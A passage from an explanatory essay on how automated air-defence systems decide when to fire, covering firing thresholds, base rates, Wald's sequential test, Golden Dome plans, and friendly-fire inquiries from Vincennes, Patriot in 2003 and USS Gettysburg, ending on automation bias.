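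The hardest part of the calculation is making the test cases representative. The simulations for ACAS X draw on months of recorded air traffic, but navies have no comparable data for a future war. Jamming may remove some of the evidence the system relies on, airliners may leave their usual routes, and damaged friendly aircraft may return fast and low without working transponders. Katz and colleagues say that designers of encounter models have to rely on expert judgement when there is too little data on a new type of aircraft. Designers of air-defence tests would have to do the same for many of the most important conditions.

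Leaving a rare case out of the trials can make the estimated error rate much too low. Suppose a system makes no wrong engagements in 30,000 trials based on peacetime traffic. Suppose also that in war, 1 per cent of friendly tracks come from damaged aircraft of a kind not in the trials, and the system fires at one in ten of them. Its wartime error rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the upper limit of one in 10,000 that the trials seemed to establish.

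When an enemy studies the defence, past attacks may be a poor guide to how often a new tactic will appear. Testers then have no reliable likelihood to use in a stress test's score. They can instead search for any attack that succeeds within the enemy's physical limits, or try to prove that none does, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for aircraft. Either way, they need to know how fast the missile flies and how sharply it can turn, which an enemy has good reason to keep secret.

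## How the threshold for firing is set

Testing can estimate how often a system will fire at friendly aircraft, but not what rate is acceptable. That depends on how bad a false engagement would be compared with a missed one. Once someone has put numbers on those two harms, a short calculation gives the firing threshold. The rarer hostile tracks are, the more evidence the system needs to reach that threshold.

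### From two harms to one threshold

Let F be the harm of firing at something friendly or civilian, M the harm of not firing at a real threat, and p the probability that the track is hostile. If the ship fires, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F, because the shot does harm only when the track is not hostile. If it holds fire, the expected harm is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which gives p > F ÷ (F + M)

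With F = 100 and M = 300, the threshold is 0.25, so the ship should fire even at a track that is nearly three times as likely to be friendly as hostile. Of four tracks exactly at the threshold, on average three are friendly and one is a missile. Firing at all four leads to a loss of 3 × 100, and holding fire leads to a loss of 1 × 300, so the two choices are equally bad.

If the track may be an airliner, with F = 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.77. In practice F has to be an average over all the non-hostile things the track might be. If one in ten non-hostile tracks is an airliner and the rest are jets with F = 100, the average is 190 and the threshold is 0.39.

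The formula assumes that the interceptor always hits. If it hits with probability k, firing prevents only that share of the harm, and the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + k × M). The table shows both versions for M = 300. (All these harms are invented.)

| Harm of a false engagement, F | Threshold if every shot hits | Threshold if 70% of shots hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
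| 300 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Having other defences raises the threshold. If a close-in gun would stop half of the missiles that the ship doesn't fire interceptors at, M falls from 300 to 150, and the threshold for F = 100 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A shortage of interceptors also raises the threshold, because every shot, whatever it hits, leaves fewer for later missiles.

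The formula applies at the last chance to fire. Before that, waiting may be better than firing or giving up, as in the earlier example of the ship that held fire for one more radar update.

### The threshold inside a written rule

A rule can imply a probability threshold without mentioning probability. Suppose a system follows the rule "fire at any inbound track faster than 300 m/s that gives no IFF reply", and 40 per cent of inbound tracks at about that speed that give no reply are missiles. The system starts firing at that speed, so the implied threshold is a 40 per cent chance that the track is a missile. A commander who chose that cut-off after weighing the harms would be treating a false engagement as two-thirds as bad as a missed one, since 40 ÷ 60 is two-thirds.

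If the number of friendly jets rises so that only 10 per cent of such tracks are missiles, the same rule now implies that a false engagement is one-ninth as bad as a missed one, even though nobody has decided that a jet's crew matters less.

In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for the Pentagon's missile defence planners, Ralston (1999) points out that existing rules of engagement already reflect the reliability of the sensors, the consequences of errors and the nature of the threat. They usually do so through intuition, which may be sound but is hard to study, justify or teach.

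Ralston gives an example with four sources of identification: IFF, a visual observer, a radar used to recognise the type of aircraft, and reports from other units over a data network. Together they can give 54 combinations of results. For each combination, the computer calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that combination is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. Under the best rules, the system fires at every aircraft whose ratio is above a chosen threshold and at none whose ratio is below it. No other rule using the same sources can hit more hostile aircraft without also hitting more friendly ones.

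A typical rule in words, according to Ralston, permits fire only if the observer or the radar indicates "hostile" and neither IFF nor the network indicates "friend". With the sensor figures Ralston made up for the example, this rule would fire at 56 per cent of hostile aircraft and 1.7 per cent of friendly ones. A rule based on likelihood ratios that fires at the same share of hostile aircraft would fire at 1.6 per cent of friendly ones, which is hardly better.

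The verbal rule has some odd results. It calls for firing at an aircraft that the observer has identified as friendly if the radar indicates "hostile" and the other two sources give no answer, a combination only eight times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Yet it calls for holding fire when an aircraft gives a valid IFF reply but the other three sources all indicate "hostile", which is 20 times as likely to come from an enemy. A commander might still want to hold fire in that case, because friendly crews need to be able to rely on their transponders.

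A sensible hand-written rule may perform almost as well as the best possible rule in the conditions it was written for, but its firing threshold does not adjust when those conditions change.

### How common hostile tracks are

Suppose a sensor flags 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of friendly aircraft. A flagged track is 99 per cent certain to be a missile only if half of all tracks are missiles, though many people would assume 99 per cent from the sensor's accuracy alone.

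If one track in 1,000 is a missile, 100,000 tracks include 100 missiles and 99,900 friendly aircraft. The sensor flags 99 of the missiles and 999 of the friendly aircraft, so a flagged track has only a 9 per cent chance of being a missile, which is below both the 0.25 and 0.77 thresholds. The share of all tracks that are hostile is called the base rate. A flag from the same sensor can justify firing when the base rate is high but not when it is low.

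The threshold formula can include the base rate directly. The ship should fire when

likelihood ratio > (F ÷ M) × (friendly tracks ÷ hostile tracks)

In Ralston's main example, 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly and the assumed losses correspond to a threshold of 90 per cent certainty, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 81. Only two of the 54 combinations reach that, and the system declares 13 per cent of hostile aircraft to be hostile. If 99 per cent of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of successful air combat, the ratio has to exceed 891. The strongest combination, in which the observer, the radar and the network all indicate "hostile" and there is no IFF reply, reaches only 270, or about 73 per cent certainty. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then never to fire.

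Better evidence lets a system declare fewer friendly aircraft hostile without missing more hostile ones. Ralston added three mediocre sources of evidence, including whether the aircraft was keeping to the agreed air routes. At the threshold that catches half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile fell from about 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This works only if the new sources are not wrong in the same cases as the old ones.

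In practice, the base rate of threats can be very low. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of the 41,000 sorties had passed all 60 batteries, one error per million observations would still have produced two or three misidentifications.

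At that ratio, a track flagged by the 99 per cent sensor would have a 2 per cent chance of being a missile. With F = 1,000 and M = 300, firing would be justified only if the sensor wrongly flagged no more than about one friendly aircraft in 15,000. These figures overstate the difficulty, because few aircraft move like a ballistic missile, and the relevant base rate is the share of missiles among tracks that look alike. But Patriot's software classified one friendly jet as a ballistic missile and another as a missile homing on the battery's radar. According to the board, the system's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most tracks would have been hostile.

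### When the system is wrong about its own sensors

A sensor's error rate can be out of date, as well as the base rate. Suppose half of all tracks are missiles, and a track flagged by a working sensor has a 99 per cent chance of being one. A fault then develops in the identification equipment, like the faults aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg before it shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, and the sensor begins to flag 60 per cent of friendly aircraft. Of 200 tracks, it flags 99 missiles and 60 friendly aircraft, so the true probability is 99 ÷ 159, or 62 per cent. The system still reports 99 per cent because it is using the old error rate.

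How much this matters depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the ship should fire either way. At 0.77, it should hold fire but would fire anyway, and it would still fire if the threshold were raised to 0.95.

Designers can include sensor faults in the model. If they assume a 5 per cent chance that the sensor is in its faulty state, the reported probability falls from 99 to 96 per cent, which better reflects the uncertainty but would rarely change the decision. Detecting the fault is more useful. A crew can compare the sensor's output with aircraft it already knows to be friendly. In tests of ten such aircraft, a healthy sensor would flag two or more less than once in 200 tests, so two flags in one test would be good grounds for switching off automatic fire.

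A single probability also can't show how much evidence lies behind it. A track may score 50 per cent because strong evidence points both ways or because there is hardly any evidence at all. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that automated identification must convey its ambiguity and ignorance as well as its estimate. A transferable belief model does this by leaving part of the belief unassigned, so that 30 per cent hostile, 30 per cent friendly and 40 per cent unknown is different from an even split. This helps an operator decide whether to look again. At the last chance to fire, however, the system still has to fire or not, so someone must decide in advance how it treats the unassigned belief.

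### The price of certainty in seconds

Waiting usually brings more evidence, and the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much waiting a given level of certainty requires. The problem came from the US Navy during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the Navy had told Captain G. S. Schuyler to use a standard test that fixed the number of observations in advance. Schuyler suspected there was a better way and told the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis so.

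Wald's answer, the sequential probability ratio test, has no fixed number of observations. After each one, the system adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, which measures the evidence so far. If the total rises above an upper line, the system declares the track hostile. If it falls below a lower line, the system declares it friendly. In between, it keeps looking. The lines depend only on the error rates that the designer is willing to accept:

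upper line = ln[(1 − missed) ÷ false]

lower line = ln[missed ÷ (1 − false)]

Here "missed" is the share of real threats that the system is allowed to dismiss, and "false" is the share of friendly tracks that it is allowed to fire at. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains that this test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same error rates.

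Suppose the radar updates once a second, and each update on a real missile adds 0.7 units of evidence on average, which roughly doubles the odds that the track is hostile. The system may miss 1 per cent of threats. If it may fire at 0.1 per cent of friendly tracks, the upper line is at 6.9 and the lower one at −4.6. For a real missile, the average time to a decision is then

(0.99 × 6.9 − 0.01 × 4.6) ÷ 0.7 = 9.7 seconds

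If the system is allowed to fire at 1 per cent of friendly tracks, the upper line drops to 4.6 and the average time to 6.4 seconds. The last column below shows how far a missile flies in that time at 850 m/s.

| Friendly tracks fired at | Upper line | Average time | Missile's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.2 s | 2.7 km |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.4 s | 5.5 km |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 9.7 s | 8.2 km |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 12.9 s | 11.0 km |

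Each tenfold reduction in false engagements adds a delay of about 3.3 seconds. In the earlier example of a ship that launches ten seconds after detection, an extra 3.3 seconds would bring the second intercept from about 4 km to about 3 km from the ship. Because updates arrive in whole seconds, the real averages would be slightly longer than those in the table.

Wald's method saves a lot of time compared with the test that Schuyler disliked, which uses a fixed number of updates. If the noise in the evidence follows a bell curve, the fixed test would need about 21 seconds to reach the 0.1 per cent rate and about 16 seconds to reach the 1 per cent rate.

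But the times in the table are averages, and a ship may wait much longer. With the 0.1 per cent limit and the same bell-curve noise, at least one missile in seven would still be between the lines after 15 seconds. Wald's test has no deadline, so if the ship runs out of time first, the system has to fall back on the cost threshold and fire if the probability is above F ÷ (F + M).

The test also assumes that each update brings independent evidence. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship with a dead transponder looks hostile at every update for the same reason, so ten updates do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. If the updates contain only half as much information as the system assumes, a total of 6.9 should be only about 3.5, and the system could fire at up to 3 per cent of friendly tracks instead of 0.1 per cent.

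Wald's two error rates also do not account for the base rate. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent, a system that tested each of the 41,000 sorties over Iraq once would have fired at about 41 of them.

### A fixed cap on false engagements

A government could set limits on errors, as Wald's test does, instead of deciding how many missed missiles are as bad as one dead aircrew. For example, it could order that the system must not fire at more than 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, and let the engineers intercept as many missiles as they can within that limit.

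Ralston considered caps of 1 per cent on both kinds of error and found that with mediocre sensors the system often gives no identification. With the four sources in the example, it would leave half of the hostile aircraft and more than a third of the friendly ones unidentified. That may be acceptable for a planner, but a ship under attack still has to decide how to respond to those aircraft, and the caps provide no rule for that decision.

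A change in the base rate also affects a cap differently from a cost threshold. The table shows both applied to 1,000 aircraft, using Ralston's sensor figures and the 90 per cent threshold from the same example.

| Rule | If 100 of the 1,000 are hostile | If 10 of the 1,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at no more than 1% of friendly aircraft | Fires at 49 hostile, 9 friendly | Fires at 5 hostile, 10 friendly |
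| Fire only above 90% certainty | Fires at 13 hostile, fewer than 1 friendly | Never fires |

When hostile aircraft become rare, the capped system still fires at the same share of friendly ones, and it hits two friendly aircraft for every hostile one. The cap doesn't state how bad a false engagement is relative to a missed one, but it implies a limit. In the first column, the weakest evidence on which the capped system fires makes the aircraft about twice as likely to be hostile as friendly, so firing makes sense only if a false engagement is at most about twice as bad as a missed one. In the second column, the same evidence makes the aircraft five times as likely to be friendly as hostile, so firing makes sense only if a false engagement is at most a fifth as bad as a missed one.

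The two approaches also respond differently to better sensors. With a better radar, a capped system will catch more missiles but may go on firing at 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, because its rule only requires it to stay within that cap. A system that minimises the combined harm from missed missiles and mistaken firings can use the better radar to reduce both.

Even so, a cap has one clear advantage over a cost ratio such as 9 to 1, which sets no specific limit. A pilot or an outside inspector can understand the cap and, given enough trials, check whether the system stays within it.

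### Whether lives can be costs at all

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to weigh the lives of an airliner's passengers against benefits elsewhere. Germany's constitutional court took a similar position in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects, violating their human dignity. It did not raise this objection to shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers.

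That case involved people whom the state would knowingly have killed. A ship's crew facing an unidentified track doesn't know whether anyone innocent is there, and imposing a small risk of death is different from deliberately killing someone. Nearly every moral view permits some risks of this kind, such as the risk an airport poses to a nearby town. A rule that forbade any risk to an airliner would forbid firing at every track that could possibly be one. If the ship was escorting a ferry, people as innocent as the airliner's passengers could die because the crew held fire.

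The objection is more persuasive as an argument about the form of the limit. Someone can accept that risk is unavoidable and still hold that each innocent person has a right not to be exposed to more than a certain level of it, however many others would benefit. On that view a cap is the right kind of limit, because it protects each friendly crew equally, whether there are ten such crews in the sky or a thousand. The changing trade-off in the table is then not a problem, because the cap was never meant to set a trade-off.

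A system can combine a cost threshold with a cap on risk by firing only if the threshold permits it and the resulting risk to each friendly aircraft stays below the cap. The threshold would be the stricter limit when hostile tracks are rare, and the cap would keep the system from firing too readily when they are common. Somebody still has to choose both numbers, and so decide how much harm to the ship to accept when the cap makes it hold fire.

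### Who chooses the numbers

In Ralston's scheme, three groups help set the threshold. Engineers measure how often each sensor is right, intelligence staff estimate the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft, and commanders judge how much harm a wrong decision would do. That harm depends on what the attackers are probably carrying, how vulnerable their likely targets are, how good the other defences are, and the military and political consequences of killing one's own side. Ralston thinks subjective judgement is probably unavoidable. He describes the sensor measurements as the hardest part to get right, because performance varies with range, altitude and many other factors.

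The ranking of the evidence depends only on the sensors. The firing threshold is set separately, using only the base rate and the harm each kind of error would cause, so a commander can change it for a new theatre without asking engineers to rebuild the identification software.

However, commanders rarely state their judgement as a ratio of harms. They influence the threshold indirectly, by choosing a weapons control status or approving rules of engagement. Changing from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" lowers the evidence a crew needs by an unspecified amount. In allied operations, countries may also need to use the same definition of "hostile" in their systems. NATO's standard *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, covers how systems combine identification data and assign an identity category.

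The threshold can also be derived from a safety standard, which limits how often something terrible may happen over a period of time. In civil aviation, designers usually work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To apply such a standard to a gun, a navy would have to convert it into a limit per track. Suppose it tolerated one false engagement per 100,000 hours of automatic operation, and 20 friendly tracks came past every hour. The gun could then fire at only one friendly track in two million. At 0.7 units per update, Wald's test would take about 20 seconds on average to reach that level of certainty, which is most of the 33 seconds that an 850 m/s missile allows. A safety board that adopted the standard could leave the ship nearly defenceless against fast missiles without realising it.

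Finally, designers set weights that nobody else may ever see, because the penalties in a weapon's software, unlike those in ACAS X, may be secret. If a commander selects among modes that all contain the same weight, the designer has in effect decided how bad it is to kill a friendly crew. It would be better to state the trade-off in words, such as "one false engagement is acceptable if it prevents three hits on the ship", and have the commander who will be accountable for the shots approve it.

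### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

US plans for Golden Dome would let the amount of human approval change during a crisis. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, said on 14 September 2026 that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, the system can move towards more automation. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence, goes further, arguing that massed and hypersonic attacks leave no time for human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

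An adjustable system makes sense because, during an attack, a larger share of tracks is hostile, so the same evidence more often justifies firing, and people have less time to check each track. But somebody has to recognise that the attack has begun. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask what happens when a track looks like both a launch and a cloud of debris, or when an adversary has learned what makes the system become more automatic.

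An invented example shows why the first of these is dangerous. Suppose the software uses the 99 per cent sensor and allows for two possibilities: peace, in which one track in 1,000 is hostile, and an attack, in which half are. It starts with odds of a million to one in favour of peace. A flagged track is about 46 times as likely during an attack as in peacetime, so four flags in a row raise the software's estimated probability of an attack above 80 per cent. From then on, it treats each new flag as almost certainly a missile. But if the sensor has developed the fault described earlier and flags 60 per cent of harmless tracks, four flags in a row will occur about one time in eight in peacetime. The fault would then both produce the false alarms and cause the software to treat them as real.

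Requiring a person to approve the change would protect against this, provided that the person had some evidence that did not come from the same sensor. Approval may be hardest to arrange in a surprise attack on the country's decision-makers, because the system would still be in its peacetime setting and the people with authority to change that setting might be the targets. According to Liang (2026), in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, Guetlein said on 17 September that Golden Dome would give priority to these "decapitation" attacks and to attacks by rogue states. The alternatives are to delegate the authority to someone less exposed or to let the software change its own setting, and both make a mistaken change more likely.

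The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. The system's first large tests, including one at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2026, were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials have not said what conditions would increase the automation, or whether the tests included any.

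A separate Pentagon project would supply the kind of probabilities such a system needs. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to companies for AI software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". These would go to analysts who approve each step, to people who only supervise, or directly to automated systems. The software must display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The 850 m/s missile would travel over 4 km in five seconds.

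A confidence score is useful for setting a threshold only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of alerts with a score of 90 are real. The requirements Peck lists include greater speed and accuracy than existing systems, but not calibration. Calibration would be difficult to test, because real attacks are rare and scores that are right at the peacetime base rate will be wrong in war. The same score might go to an analyst who has a minute to question it and to an automated system that acts on it at once. A threshold that suits the analyst, who can still reject the alert, would be too low for the automated system.

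## Whether a human supervisor makes fast air defence safer

The main reason to keep a person between an alert and the weapon is that they can reject a wrong alert before the weapon fires. The best evidence on whether people do this in time comes from inquiries into four occasions when US crews shot down an airliner or friendly jets, even though someone had the power to stop the shot each time.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

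The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The cruiser was one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, which recorded the aircraft's path and every button the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the data with the crew's reports. The times below are in GMT and come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

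| Time | Aegis data | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 ft | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | 40 miles | Reported an IFF code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | Captain planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 ft | Captain held fire |
| After 06:53:45 | Within about 15 miles, still climbing | Reported it descending and speeding up |
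| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Two missiles hit |

The report of an F-14 was based on a military code that one operator's equipment picked up once. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield, and it would follow the aircraft only if moved by hand, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a civil aircraft code, although an attacker could have sent one too.

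The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer who made it had a display that showed a steady climb. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking his own display, and the large screens that the captain was watching could not show altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the Navy sent to study the crew suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening misread whatever doesn't fit.

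Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes, but was also directing the gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship heeling in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. The head of US Central Command, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

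The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Central Command's chief thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the warship. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon did fault one officer for not verifying what he told the captain. The defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense file.

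A rule written in advance had also made the crew more likely to fire. Under standing guidance, crews were to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Central Command then ordered its staff to correct that guidance. Crowe wrote that even without the F-14 report, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker.

A stricter rule might have saved the airliner, but it would also have reduced protection. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots (195 m/s), so a system that fired only at objects faster than 250 m/s would not have fired at it. That limit would suit a defence against fast missiles. But the crew feared a fighter, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, so speed did not distinguish the airliner from an F-14.

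The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he chose to wait because it was not using a radar, as an attacking fighter might. In the extra two minutes or so, the crew received a false report and no better evidence. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account, says that the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If so, two crews reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, and having a person decide did not by itself determine the outcome.

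### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On Vincennes, people disregarded accurate data from the machine. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews accepted what the machine got wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that Patriot can automatically identify a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and IFF reply. It also sorts tracks by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The type was crucial in 2003 because of the batteries' orders. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. If the software misclassified a friendly aircraft as either kind of missile, the crew was allowed to shoot at it and had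 very little time to think.

That happened to a British Tornado early on 23 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry blamed a failure linked to the aircraft's IFF equipment and inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet. The Defense Science Board adds that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and that a battery's links to other units were so poor that it could be "very much alone". The operators therefore had little information with which to check Patriot's classification.

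Commanders then tried to tighten human control. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher back to ready. This was meant to let crews check again before firing.

Some days later, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

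The new safeguard used the same switch for preparing to fire and for authorising the shot. An officer could therefore authorise a shot while believing that the decision had yet to be made. Separate controls would have prevented that mistake, but not the false track.

The Defense Science Board describes the F-18 as an aircraft that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. But if the track was false from the start, as in Hawley's version, querying it for an IFF reply could not have revealed the jet. The supervising officer would have needed to discover, perhaps from another radar, that there was no missile.

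An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what they were trained to do. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army made automatic mode the default in its 2002 guidance and drilled crews to react quickly and trust the system. They also write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. This presumably refers to the Tornado, since the F-18 battery was in automatic mode. If so, a human was in the loop when the Tornado was lost and on the loop when the F-18 was lost.

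After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. That left too little time for many ballistic missile engagements and, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on defence against them was never tested.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

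Late on 21 December 2024, GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected. The second passed about 100 ft from the other. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles, and had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

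Air Force Times, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had had repeated faults for weeks in its IFF system and in Link 16, the data link that connects ships and aircraft. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. The control-room watch was changing at about the same time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

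The machine showed the jets as "unknown", which was reasonable given the faulty equipment. People judged them to be two missiles, believing that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. If both beliefs had been true, an inbound aircraft with no friendly marking would probably have been hostile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watchstanders did not know the IFF was out of order.

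A machine safeguard may also have failed for the same reason. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says that the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile shot and cannot fire at a target that gives a valid reply. If the IFF was faulty, the person and the safeguard were both relying on the same missing signal.

Other people quickly realized something was wrong. At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the crews had taken for a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The two missiles were only about a minute apart, so the order came far too late to prevent the second shot. TWZ also reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire.

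Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They concluded that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The Navy relieved the captain about a month later, according to Air Force Times and TWZ.

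U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the main causes as too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty of sailors to speak up when they think a superior is making a mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The crew had not helped plan that night's air strikes and did not know when or how the jets would return.

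The control room already had enough people to notice the error, but they had not practised enough together and had no reliable way for one person with doubts to call an immediate halt. Adding more people would not necessarily have helped.

### When the person has no automatic mode to blame

People also misidentify aircraft when no machine is making the choice for them. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, reportedly because a Kuwaiti fighter pilot misidentified all three and shot at them.

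The Defense Science Board records that the crew of a US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery in the 2003 war, believing it was an enemy missile site. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone, which survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

These cases weaken the assumption that it is safe to return an air defence to human control when its automation looks doubtful. They don't show that a machine would have done better. A computer with the same poor identification data might also have fired, possibly sooner.

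### Why monitoring is harder than operating

Hawley argues that monitoring an automatic weapon is harder than operating one, although designers often leave a person in charge because they expect monitoring to be easier. An operator who tracks aircraft by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of the sky as part of the work. A person monitoring the machine has little to do for hours, and must then build that picture in seconds, find the machine's mistake and decide what to do instead.

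In an email to Hawley's laboratory, an Army general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot stay fully alert for long when nothing happens. A machine that is nearly always right makes this worse, because each uneventful day gives people another reason not to check it.

Operators who rarely control an engagement also lose skill and get slower at it. Yet they need deeper knowledge than before, because they have to understand how the software makes decisions well enough to recognise a bad one. Simulators help, but the rare, strange situations where a person is most needed are the hardest to train for. Government policies and most treaty proposals nevertheless depend on a person being able to step in.

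Hawley had given most of these warnings in a 1992 paper, after Patriot was first used against ballistic missiles in the Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army considered Patriot a success. It then shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers' skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied because of 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

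Later changes partly fixed this. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications, and the Army has added more oversight before crews fire. But as of 2017, Hawley wrote, training was not much longer, soldiers still left the job before they were proficient, and mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests that departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

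This is one experienced psychologist's argument. He supports it with research on pilots and other operators but does not give an error rate for well-trained Patriot crews. He also thinks that a crew that distrusts the automation and interferes too much could lose the battle against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

### What automation bias explains

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even against other evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no warning and acting on a wrong instruction from it. The Tornado shootdown fits the second. Gettysburg's crew gave too much weight to missing information, because they took the lack of IFF and Link 16 signals to mean that no friendly aircraft was there.

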